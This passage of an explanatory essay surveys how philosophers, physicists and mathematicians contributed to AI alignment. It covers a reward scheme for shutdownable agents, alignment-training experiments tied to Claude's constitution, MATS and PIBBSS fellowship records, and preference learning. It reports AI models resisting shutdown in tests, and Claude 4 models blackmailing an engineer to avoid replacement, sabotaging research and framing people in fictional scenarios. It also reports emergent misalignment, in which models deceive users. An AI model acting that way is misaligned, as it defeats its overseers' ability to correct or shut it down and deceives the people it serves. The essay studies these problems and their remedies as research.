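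Some philosophers consider incomplete preferences irrational, because an agent with such preferences can make a series of trades and end up paying for something it could have had free. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. He cares less about whether such an agent counts as rational than about whether engineers can build it.

### The reward scheme

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays a series of runs in the same environment. For each coin it collects, it receives

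reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and k is the number of available lengths. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If there are two lengths and the first ten runs were all long, the scheme multiplies the reward in the next run by 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if that run is long, and by 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69, if it is short.

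The agent could earn the most by alternating, but it has no memory of earlier runs and cannot tell which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, every policy with the highest expected reward picks a length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collects as many coins as possible in the time available.

They tested the scheme in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They measured two things:

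- **Usefulness** is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.
- **Neutrality** is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often, about 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

After 131,072 runs each, ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.94 for usefulness but 0.20 for neutrality, because they nearly always pressed the button. Ten agents trained with the new scheme averaged 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality.

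Dividing by m is a weakness because nobody knows the highest possible reward for most real tasks. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another experiment without the division, varying one coin's value from 0.01 to 100 times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, so a rough estimate of m may be enough.

### From lookup tables to language models

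The gridworld agents were lookup tables, which are much simpler than neural networks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), again including Thornley, trained neural networks instead. On boards they had not trained on, agents using the new scheme scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. They were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. This surprised the researchers, who suggested that choosing at random had kept the agents from fitting their training boards too closely.

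They also trained two open 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions. Each question offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. On new kinds of task, each model scored almost 1 on both measures.

A harder test resembled the paperclip example. The models could give up some score to make a longer run more likely, a trade they had never been trained to refuse. The trade always raised the expected score but lowered the score for every given run length. After training, the average probability of making the trade fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. A fully neutral agent would never make it, so the training made the models only partly neutral. But before training, the trade had been Qwen's most likely answer on 59% of the questions and Llama's on 53%. Afterward, it was the most likely answer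 on 1% or less for each model.

Cullen and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to weigh trade-offs or only to avoid one kind of answer. Qwen correctly still tended to delay shutdown when delaying improved the score for every length. Llama had become reluctant to delay even then, so it had learned something cruder than neutrality. Neither model was acting as an agent with tools, and both are small by the standards of 2026.

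The theorems, the diagnosis and the idea of incomplete preferences, which the economist Robert Aumann had formalised in 1962, came from decision theory. The training algorithms all came from machine learning. Thornley had expected this division of labour, writing in 2024 that philosophers could "ally with machine learning engineers to design the training regimen". The papers don't record which co-author contributed what.

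ML researchers had worked on the shutdown problem before him but proposed other solutions. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong identified learning algorithms that don't learn to avoid interruptions. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley described an agent that is unsure of its own goal and treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should stop. No ML group seems to have come up with the idea of using incomplete preferences independently.

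### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts both the diagnosis and the remedy. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the agent in Thornley's first theorem has not been asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop also gives the agent information, since people seldom make one urgently without a reason. An agent that cares at all about human preferences might resist shutdown in general and still comply with a clear request.

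Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad considers it a much larger step to expect an agent to continue towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

Experiments on current models are consistent with both views. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88–95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting, which suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions.

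Thorstad's first objection is stronger against the claim that resistance is likely than against the remedy, because a backup for misaligned agents can't rely on those agents to respect a request. His objection about lost performance is more damaging. If an agent can collect 2 coins in a short run or 100 in a long one, choosing at random gives it an average of 51, and the loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins. The usefulness score doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Even in the original gridworld, a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5 coins, while an ordinary one can collect 3. When Thornley and colleagues reported only a small penalty for safety, they meant that training took about as long.

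Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. Thornley argues on theoretical grounds that a deployed agent would not pick lengths at random. It would behave roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment, and who gets on with her work. But such an agent might fail to protect itself when its user wants it to keep running. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents do without the allowance for length.

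Neutrality might be as hard to instil reliably as good values, which would make it a poor backup. Thornley expects it to be easier, because it is a simple condition and trainers can observe how long a run lasts, but nobody has compared the two. A neutral agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. A reply posted under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out, but argues that an agent would not go to extra trouble to do it secretly.

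### The authors of Claude's constitution

Thornley distrusts attempts to train an aversion to resisting shutdown directly, because what counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by pleasing the user does not. Anthropic has taken nearly the opposite approach by describing to its models at length the character it wants them to have.

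*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the published version of this description, lists Askell and Carlsmith as lead authors. The other named authors are Chris Olah, the former theoretical physicist Jared Kaplan, and Holden Karnofsky, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell, like Carlsmith, trained in philosophy. She studied at Dundee and Oxford and completed a doctorate at New York University in 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Amanda Askell*. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many people. She worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2021.

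Anthropic was using an earlier version of the constitution before publishing it. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training. The constitution of January 2026 keeps almost all of that text and is more than twice as long. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

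The clearest philosophical choice in Claude's constitution is to favour good values and judgement over strict rules. Philosophers have argued about this since Aristotle, who held that no set of rules can replace practical wisdom. Rules are predictable and easy to check, but they fail in unforeseen cases. Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, and try to explain the rules they do set. They also avoid tying words like "good" to any one ethical theory. They ask Claude to object openly if it disagrees with being shut down, but not to undermine legitimate human oversight.

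Part of their case against rules is that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, may come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about helping. Experiments would need to test whether narrow rules generalize in this way and whether explanations generalize better.

### What training on the constitution did

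Anthropic's researchers published relevant experiments in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a group that includes Askell and Olah, wanted to correct a known fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in such scenarios:

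| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data is the most striking because its situations were so different from the test: a person faced the dilemma, and Claude only discussed it. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asked how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios close to the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

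In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution before any chat training. Claude wrote these documents, which imitated blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. Training on them and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not fully adopted the character.

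Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the failure of the near-copies of the test better than the success of the advice data. The two accounts are compatible if the successful methods are exceptions, or if they work on the behaviours Kutasov and colleagues measured but not on many others. Kutasov and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on older Sonnet and Haiku models, and they warn that they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

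### The text and the training method

These experiments provide some evidence that the constitution helped reduce misbehaviour. To make the advice data, Claude drafted a reply, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. But leaving out this step removed both the constitution's guidance and a round of careful editing, and Kutasov and colleagues did not report trying the same step with a different text.

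Researchers used a much shorter text to produce the examples with more ethical reasoning. They added a paragraph of instructions while Claude wrote its replies, then deleted it before training. In the best version, they told Claude to be open about its uncertainty, reject deception, work within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on those replies also reduced misbehaviour, to about 3%, though the training scenarios closely resembled the test.

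Other gains came from how the models were trained. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about Claude's values better from documents than from chat conversations containing the same information. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the exercises never required the tools. The researchers wrote that any set of stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might have worked.

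These tests therefore give fairly good support to the philosophers' main idea, that explaining reasons works better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. There is much less evidence that the explanations have to come from philosophers. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of that, which would use the same method to train copies of one model on constitutions of equal length, some written by philosophers and others by lawyers, engineers or novelists.

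## What the records of two training programmes show

The seven cases all began with published research. Training programmes keep wider records, which also cover fellows whose projects produced little and sometimes rejected applicants. Two programmes, PIBBSS and MATS, have published useful figures. PIBBSS recruits mainly from outside ML and supported Adam Shai's early work on belief states. MATS takes people of any background, and its former fellows include Riechers, Hoogland and Chughtai.

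### Three summers of PIBBSS fellows

PIBBSS pairs researchers from other fields with alignment mentors for about three months. For its first fellowship, in 2022, it chose 20 people from 121 applicants. PIBBSS gives approximate numbers for their fields:

| Field | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Formal philosophy and philosophy of science | 5 |
| Physics, complex systems and network theory | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
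| Evolutionary biology, genomics and other biology | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Of the 20 fellows, six had almost no previous contact with alignment, and ten knew of it but had not followed the technical discussion. The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternatives.

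The organisers compared the projects by topic, not by the fellows' fields. About half of the projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and physicists already study similar questions, so fellows on these projects could keep using much of their own vocabulary.

About five other fellows worked on the foundations of aligning modern ML systems, using ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics. They had a harder time, because they first had to work out what in a neural network corresponded to, for example, natural selection. Most of those who succeeded already knew some ML.

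This is PIBBSS's clearest evidence about what outsiders need from ML, but it depends on the organisers' impressions of a few projects. Other people could not easily check those impressions. When a commenter asked why the review had no links to the most promising work, one reply was that much of it was still unpublished. The organisers blamed this partly on academic incentives, which had led fellows to aim for full papers when a quick post would have let others respond sooner.

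*Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes the typical fellow in the 2023 cohort of 18 as late in a doctorate or in a postdoctoral post, with about three years more research experience than the 2022 average. The two organisers were considerably more excited about this cohort's research. They had also started asking each fellow for three progress reports, so the improvement may not have come from experience alone.

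The topics varied widely. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how liability law could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, tested whether groups of language models have abilities that single models lack.

Guillaume Corlouer examined whether singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning, also describes gradient descent, which is one of the main doubts about the theory. He simulated training in very simple singular models. The theory agreed with training when training moved from a regular region to a singular one, but seemed to conflict with it when training got stuck in a singular region.

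Nischal Mainali used geometric methods from neuroscience to study language models. Nora and Dusan quote an unnamed fellow who had learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. The fellow still considered the geometry of neural populations a good candidate for further work.

### The 2024 results and a mathematician's contribution

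The fellowship moved to London in 2024, and PIBBSS lists 12 projects for that year. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them 7 out of 10 or more, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. These ratings are good, but the mentors had helped to shape the projects they were judging, and there was no comparison group of ML-trained fellows. One mentor gave a more informative assessment, calling a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability).

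Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied the features that sparse autoencoders identify. He found that these features don't appear independently, and that some occur together far more often than others. Researchers who interpret features one at a time could miss such patterns. Baram Sosis tried several ways of measuring a language model's beliefs while it reasons step by step. Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of cause and effect at different levels of description, and Euan McLean proposed experiments to look for consciousness in language models.

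Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory. He derived higher-order and constant terms that Watanabe's free energy formula leaves out. These terms can matter when the number of training examples is moderate. In the earlier example of two competing solutions, the posterior shifted to the more complex one at about 9,100 examples. If that solution's constant term is also higher by 10, the shift comes at about 10,200.

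He also extended the Jeffreys prior to singular models. The Jeffreys prior is a standard way for a Bayesian to assign probabilities to parameter settings before seeing any data. The usual version gives no weight to singular points, which matter most in the theory.

PIBBSS's organisers thought that Liokumovich might not have moved into this work without the fellowship. He was still taking part in April 2026, when he led a discussion on the geometry of activations at one of the organisation's workshops. Like Murfet, he is a mathematician who found a theory in alignment research that already needed his kind of mathematics.

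PIBBSS (2026) held a fellowship cohort in London that summer and planned another, of about 20 researchers, in Cape Town from November. It counts more than 73 alumni and mentions alumni jobs at Anthropic, UK AISI, Google and several universities. It does not break these figures down by field, so they do not show whether physicists, for example, stayed in alignment more often than philosophers.

### A narrower bet on physics

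PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence or PrincInt, has also begun to hire its own researchers. In July 2026, PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* announced a research division that uses statistical physics for interpretability. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from a few large-scale quantities, without following every molecule. PrincInt hopes to find similar quantities for neural networks.

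Dmitry Vaintrob leads the work on theory, and Andrew Mack leads a team building interpretability tools. Ari Brill's team creates artificial data with a known structure, so that researchers can check whether a tool recovers that structure. Shai and Riechers also knew the structure of their data when they trained transformers on Mess3. Brill wants data that is more like natural data, and he bases its structure on percolation theory, which describes how random connections form clusters.

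At the launch, the team hoped to publish a benchmark based on such data within a year. The theory team wanted to find, within a few months, a quantity that predicts an important change in both a real model and a simplified one.

PrincInt's April workshop brought together physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and ML theorists. One of them, Gaia Grosso, was adapting a method for finding rare signals in particle physics experiments so that it could detect unusual activity inside language models. But the organiser acknowledged in a review that many participants knew only part of the existing safety research, and that some talks were entirely about physics methods or entirely about interpretability. Four years after the first fellowship, connecting physics and interpretability was still hard, even for established scientists who wanted to do it.

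### How MATS scored its applicants

MATS has much larger numbers. A detailed analysis of its selection process appeared online in May 2026, with an unsigned overview, MATS (2026). The notes to one of the 31 separate analyses, MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026), mention a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's coding assistant reads its instructions from files of that name, so an AI system probably did some of the work. In several places the prose contradicts the tables, which are probably more reliable because they are closer to the data.

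About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications and then graded each applicant's skills. For empirical research, the grades produced one composite score:

score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skill = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics made up 7% of the total, compared with 17.5% for ML engineering. Roughly the top 600 went on to the final stage, where they applied to individual "streams", each run by one or more mentors. The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) counts an applicant as ranked if at least one stream put them on its list. Mentors ranked 189 people by this measure, and MATS made 126 offers, according to MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*.

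The analysis covers skills and degree level but not field of study. A mathematician, a physicist or someone with an ML doctorate could each have a high score for mathematics. The results can therefore show which skills mentors wanted, but they give only indirect evidence about how well people from each field did.

Even the figures on degrees are doubtful. The text of MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree and a modest fall in the share with doctorates, but its table shows the bachelor's share falling from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The doctoral share rises from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, then drops to 8% in the last. The percentages for the last cohort add up to only 75%, so missing answers may explain much of that drop.

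### What mentors chose

MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) used logistic regression to estimate how each skill affected an applicant's chance of making a mentor's list when the other skills were equal. It made separate estimates for three areas of research, including capability evaluations, which test whether models can do dangerous things, and control and oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models that might misbehave.

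| Skill | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Research skill, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| ML engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |
| Applicants in the regression | 325 | 335 | 325 |

The coefficients are standardised, so each one gives the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher. In interpretability, a mathematics score that much higher multiplied an applicant's odds of making a list by about 3.2 (the exponential of 1.16), which would raise a 7% chance to about 19%. The same difference in research skill multiplied the odds by about 2.2, and in ML engineering by only about 1.3.

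Interpretability mentors therefore seem to have given mathematics far more weight than it had in the composite score. This fits the cases, in which Fourier transforms, representation theory and algebraic geometry all helped researchers study networks. ML skills may still have mattered, because most of the applicants had already passed a screen that gave those skills more weight than mathematics, and such preselection can distort the coefficients.

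The sample was also small. Mentors ranked 41 of the 604 people who applied to interpretability streams, and the regression may have left out some of the 41 because it needed a complete set of scores. It also left out Neel Nanda, who selects his fellows separately.

Mathematics was of little use in the other two areas. Among applicants for capability evaluations, ML engineering had the largest positive coefficient, and mathematics and soft skills had negative ones. However, the five scores predicted mentors' choices much less well here than in interpretability. Software engineering and soft skills counted most for control and oversight. The effect of mathematics in that area is strongly negative according to the text, but the table gives a small positive figure.

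MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* (2026) combined all the empirical streams in one regression with 480 applicants, of whom mentors had ranked 65. Research skill again had a large positive coefficient, followed by mathematics at +0.522, while ML engineering was slightly negative at −0.195. These coefficients are not standardised, so their sizes cannot be compared with those for the separate areas. Applicants with more ML engineering experience thus did no better in the final stage than others with the same scores for everything else. *Part A* describes the coefficient for mathematics as smaller than the existing weights would suggest, but the table shows that the weight for mathematics derived from the data is 23% of the total, more than three times its 7% in the composite.

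This regression also left out 311 applicants. According to MATS, 791 applicants for empirical research reached the final stage by various routes, and mentors ranked 147 of them. Mentors ranked 26% of the applicants left out of the regression, compared with 14% of those in it. If the two groups also had different skills, the coefficients could be misleading.

Other results suggest that mentors looked for qualities that the composite score missed. Twenty-three of the applicants were Nanda's trainees, and 14 of them scored too low for the final stage. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) reports that eight of those 14 still made a list, probably through his own selection process. That is 57%, about the same as the rate among the trainees who had passed (five out of nine). Nanda had already chosen and worked with these people, so he knew things about them that a language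 model could not extract from an application.

Mentors on more theoretical projects also ranked applicants very differently from the composite. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* (2026) reports rank correlations of −0.52 for ARC, zero for Murfet and Hoogland's stream and +0.15 for Abram Demski's. A score designed for empirical work may not suit theorists, but these streams ranked only 6, 5 and 13 people, so each correlation is weak evidence by itself.

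In a test of research judgement, 393 applicants assessed an imaginary line of research. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports that the test predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite did. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so the test captured something the composite did not. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants with the top grade and 12% of those graded below expectations.

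### The discount for distant fields

MATS also reduced the research score when an applicant's experience did not match the streams they had chosen. Directly relevant experience kept its full value, experience in an adjacent area counted for 85%, and experience in a distant area counted for 60%.

The scores run from 0 to 4. A perfect 4 for research in a distant field would therefore become 2.4, and because research makes up half of the composite, the total would fall by 0.8. In *A4*, empirical applicants who reached the final stage averaged 2.46, and those rejected earlier averaged 1.78. The discount could thus lower an outsider's score by more than the gap between those two groups.

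MATS tested other discounts, and none predicted mentors' choices noticeably better than 0.60. This is the strongest finding against outsiders in the analysis, because it suggests that the discount reflected mentors' own preference for experience close to their work, not one introduced by the language model.

But the test covered only values from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant experience, not full credit or even the 0.85 that adjacent experience received. The results also differed little, so a somewhat milder or harsher discount would have worked about as well.

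A physicist who had published on interpretability could count as directly relevant to an interpretability stream, while an ML researcher who had spent years on image compression might not, so "distant" does not mean "from outside ML". The discount would most affect applicants who had not yet done any related work. Lacking contacts in the field could also hurt their chances, because a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other type.

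### What predicted performance

Mentors choose fellows before they have worked with them, so their choices are predictions. For earlier cohorts, MATS could compare applications with the ratings mentors gave during the programme. The ratings cover domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, but they mostly reflect one general impression. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026), a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation, although the paper's text puts the upper end at 80%.

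MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) tried to predict these ratings from test scores, level of education, a count of relevant skills and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' assessments:

| Cohort | Fellows in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

The prose repeatedly gives the result as less than 25%, which is true of only one of the three cohorts. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also lists smaller samples, 37 and 58, for two of the cohorts.

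Even the figures in the table are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them. In cohort 7, which had 57 fellows, five random predictors would explain about 9% of the variation in ratings on average, so the actual result is no better than chance. Nine random predictors would explain about 14% in cohort 8 and 17% in cohort 9. The applications for those two cohorts probably did contain some useful information, but most of what determined a fellow's rating was not in them.

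MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a better coding test result than an unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among the people admitted, the correlation between test results and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. Few people with poor results got in, which may partly hide a real effect, but there is no sign that better coders made better fellows among those admitted.

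Human judgement of applicants' research predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better than counts of their skills did. In MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (2026), counts of the skills that a language model found in applicants' CVs explained 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' ratings for cohorts 8 and 9. Reviewers' scores for independence in research, publication record, technical execution and motivation explained 16% and 18%. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) found that publication record was also the best single predictor of whether fellows in those cohorts later published. A scientist from another field may have a long publication record, but the analysis does not show whether papers outside AI counted for as much as papers on AI.

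In a 2025 survey of alumni, 32 respondents said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs and 24 said it had given them professional connections. The text of MATS (2026) nevertheless ranks skills below connections and credentials. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more likely to do so.

The results depend on how performance is measured. Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their joint stream a five-hour research engineering test, which 87 completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* (2026) found almost no relationship between applicants' test results and their composite scores. Mathematical skill, which helped most with interpretability mentors, was no advantage in this test. Applicants with higher mathematics scores did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.17, although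 the range of uncertainty includes zero.

The analysis appeared before mentors had rated the 2026 fellows, the first group for whom MATS gave less weight to distantly related experience. It could therefore show that mentors preferred applicants with closely related research, but not whether those applicants went on to do better work.

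## Which skills seem to have mattered

The MATS records show what mentors look for in applicants, and the seven cases show how people from outside ML later used their training and how much they needed from others.

| Case | What outsiders brought | What came from ML | Did ML-trained researchers get there too? | How the result stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Fourier analysis, group theory, simplified models from physics | The discovery of grokking, and practice at looking inside transformers | Mostly: they published the first pictures of the circle and later a unifying theory | Solid for small networks |
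| Belief-state geometry | Computational mechanics, experimental design from neuroscience | Knowledge of transformers, software for inspecting them | In part: they found game boards in activations but did not predict the shape | Holds in models of up to 9 billion parameters, on artificial prompts |
| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry, statistical physics | The sampling method behind the estimates | They had related measures of complexity, but not the theory | Works in small models; estimates for large ones are in doubt |
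| Sparse coding | The 1996 objective and its demonstration on photographs | Fast algorithms, and the engineering to scale them up | Yes, they had used it since 2006 | Good for exploring; simple probes usually do better on a known target |
| Logical induction and ARC | Definitions and proofs | Almost nothing for logical induction; networks to test on for ARC | No, but few tried | The theorem stands but is impractical; ARC beats sampling on random networks only |
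| Reading a model's beliefs | Objections to existing probes, an account of belief | Probes, datasets, computing time | Yes for the failure of the probes, no for the account of belief | The objections held up; the account is largely untested |
| Shutdown and Claude's constitution | Incomplete preferences, arguments for judgement over rules | All the training methods | They proposed other answers to the shutdown problem | Partial success in small language models; explaining reasons seems to help |

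ML-trained researchers reached most of the result in three cases: modular addition, sparse coding and the failure of the belief probes. Logical induction is the only result that needed almost nothing from ML, and is also the furthest from any working system.

### Theories, controls and definitions

In five of the cases, the outsiders used a theory that was already years old. The theory of incomplete preferences dates from 1962, the sparse coding objective from 1996 and Watanabe's book from 2009. Progress came when somebody used the theory to make a testable claim about a network, such as the prediction that one attention head would fail at a version of Mess3 where two would succeed. Knowing the theory was not enough, since Shai knew computational mechanics for years without having a use for it.

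Most of the work also needed mathematics, but the level varied widely. The clock algorithm uses school trigonometry, while singular learning theory relies on a theorem that many professional mathematicians never use. MATS's interpretability mentors, who favoured applicants with high mathematics scores, may have cared more about ease with unfamiliar formulas than knowledge of any particular branch of mathematics.

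Good controls changed more minds than theorems did. Stander's team settled much of the dispute over group multiplication by replacing one function in the network, and researchers at Google DeepMind used random words to show what contrast-consistent search was finding. Shai's use of shuffled beliefs as a control probably owes something to his years in a laboratory, but ML-trained researchers ran equally careful tests.

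Careful definitions have taken longer to produce results. Garrabrant and colleagues needed the right definition before they could prove anything, and most of their theorem's value lies in that definition. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief are clear enough to guide an experiment but have not yet been fully tested. ARC still lacks a formal definition of "mechanistic", the central word in its programme.

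Help with machine learning came from mentors, other fellows, co-authors, and borrowed code and data. Philosophers depended on it most once they wanted to change a model's behaviour, because a distinction or a theorem about preferences doesn't show how to train a model. Physicists and neuroscientists were already used to running experiments or simulations, so they mainly had to learn about a new object of study. Mathematicians could work alone as long as their questions could be settled by proof.

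### What ML-trained researchers did

The table leaves out most of the work that has changed commercial AI systems. Learning from human preferences is the obvious example. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They trained a network to predict the answers with the formula

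P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R is the total reward that the network assigns to a clip. If A's total is higher by 1, the network predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. The agent then learned by trying to earn this predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone having written a definition of a backflip.

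The formula came from statistics, where Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had used it in 1952. The hard part was training two networks at once, since each changes the data the other learns from. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

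Even the teams that worked on learning from preferences had mixed training. Leike's doctorate was on reinforcement learning, and his co-author Shane Legg's was on machine intelligence. But their co-authors Christiano and Dario Amodei trained in theoretical computer science and physics, respectively. Ouyang and Ryan Lowe both worked on the 2022 study; Ouyang has a doctorate in psychology, while Lowe trained in ML. This work is therefore better evidence for the value of ML skills than of an ML degree.

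Ethan Perez is a clearer case, since his doctorate at New York University was in natural language processing. In 2022 he and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. The idea is easy to state, but carrying it out took access to very large models and experience in getting varied, useful questions out of them.

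MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* names Perez as the leading example of an "Iterator", a researcher who runs experiments in quick succession and learns from each. It also lists Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks as Iterators. Nanda's degree is in mathematics, so Iterators do not all come from the same background.

The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a broader case for experiment, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment will probably advance the same way. It expresses particular doubt about Christiano's theoretical programme at ARC. ARC's result for random networks partly answers this doubt, but the methods companies use to train their models still support the essay's view.

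### Owain Evans

Owain Evans has a first degree in philosophy and mathematics from Columbia and a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). MIT's library lists the doctorate as one in linguistics, presumably because the two subjects share a department. Someone who knew only his degrees would probably expect him to do conceptual work.

He now runs Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and is best known for his experiments. The most famous result is emergent misalignment, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team trained GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice, deceiving users and sometimes praising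 the Nazis.

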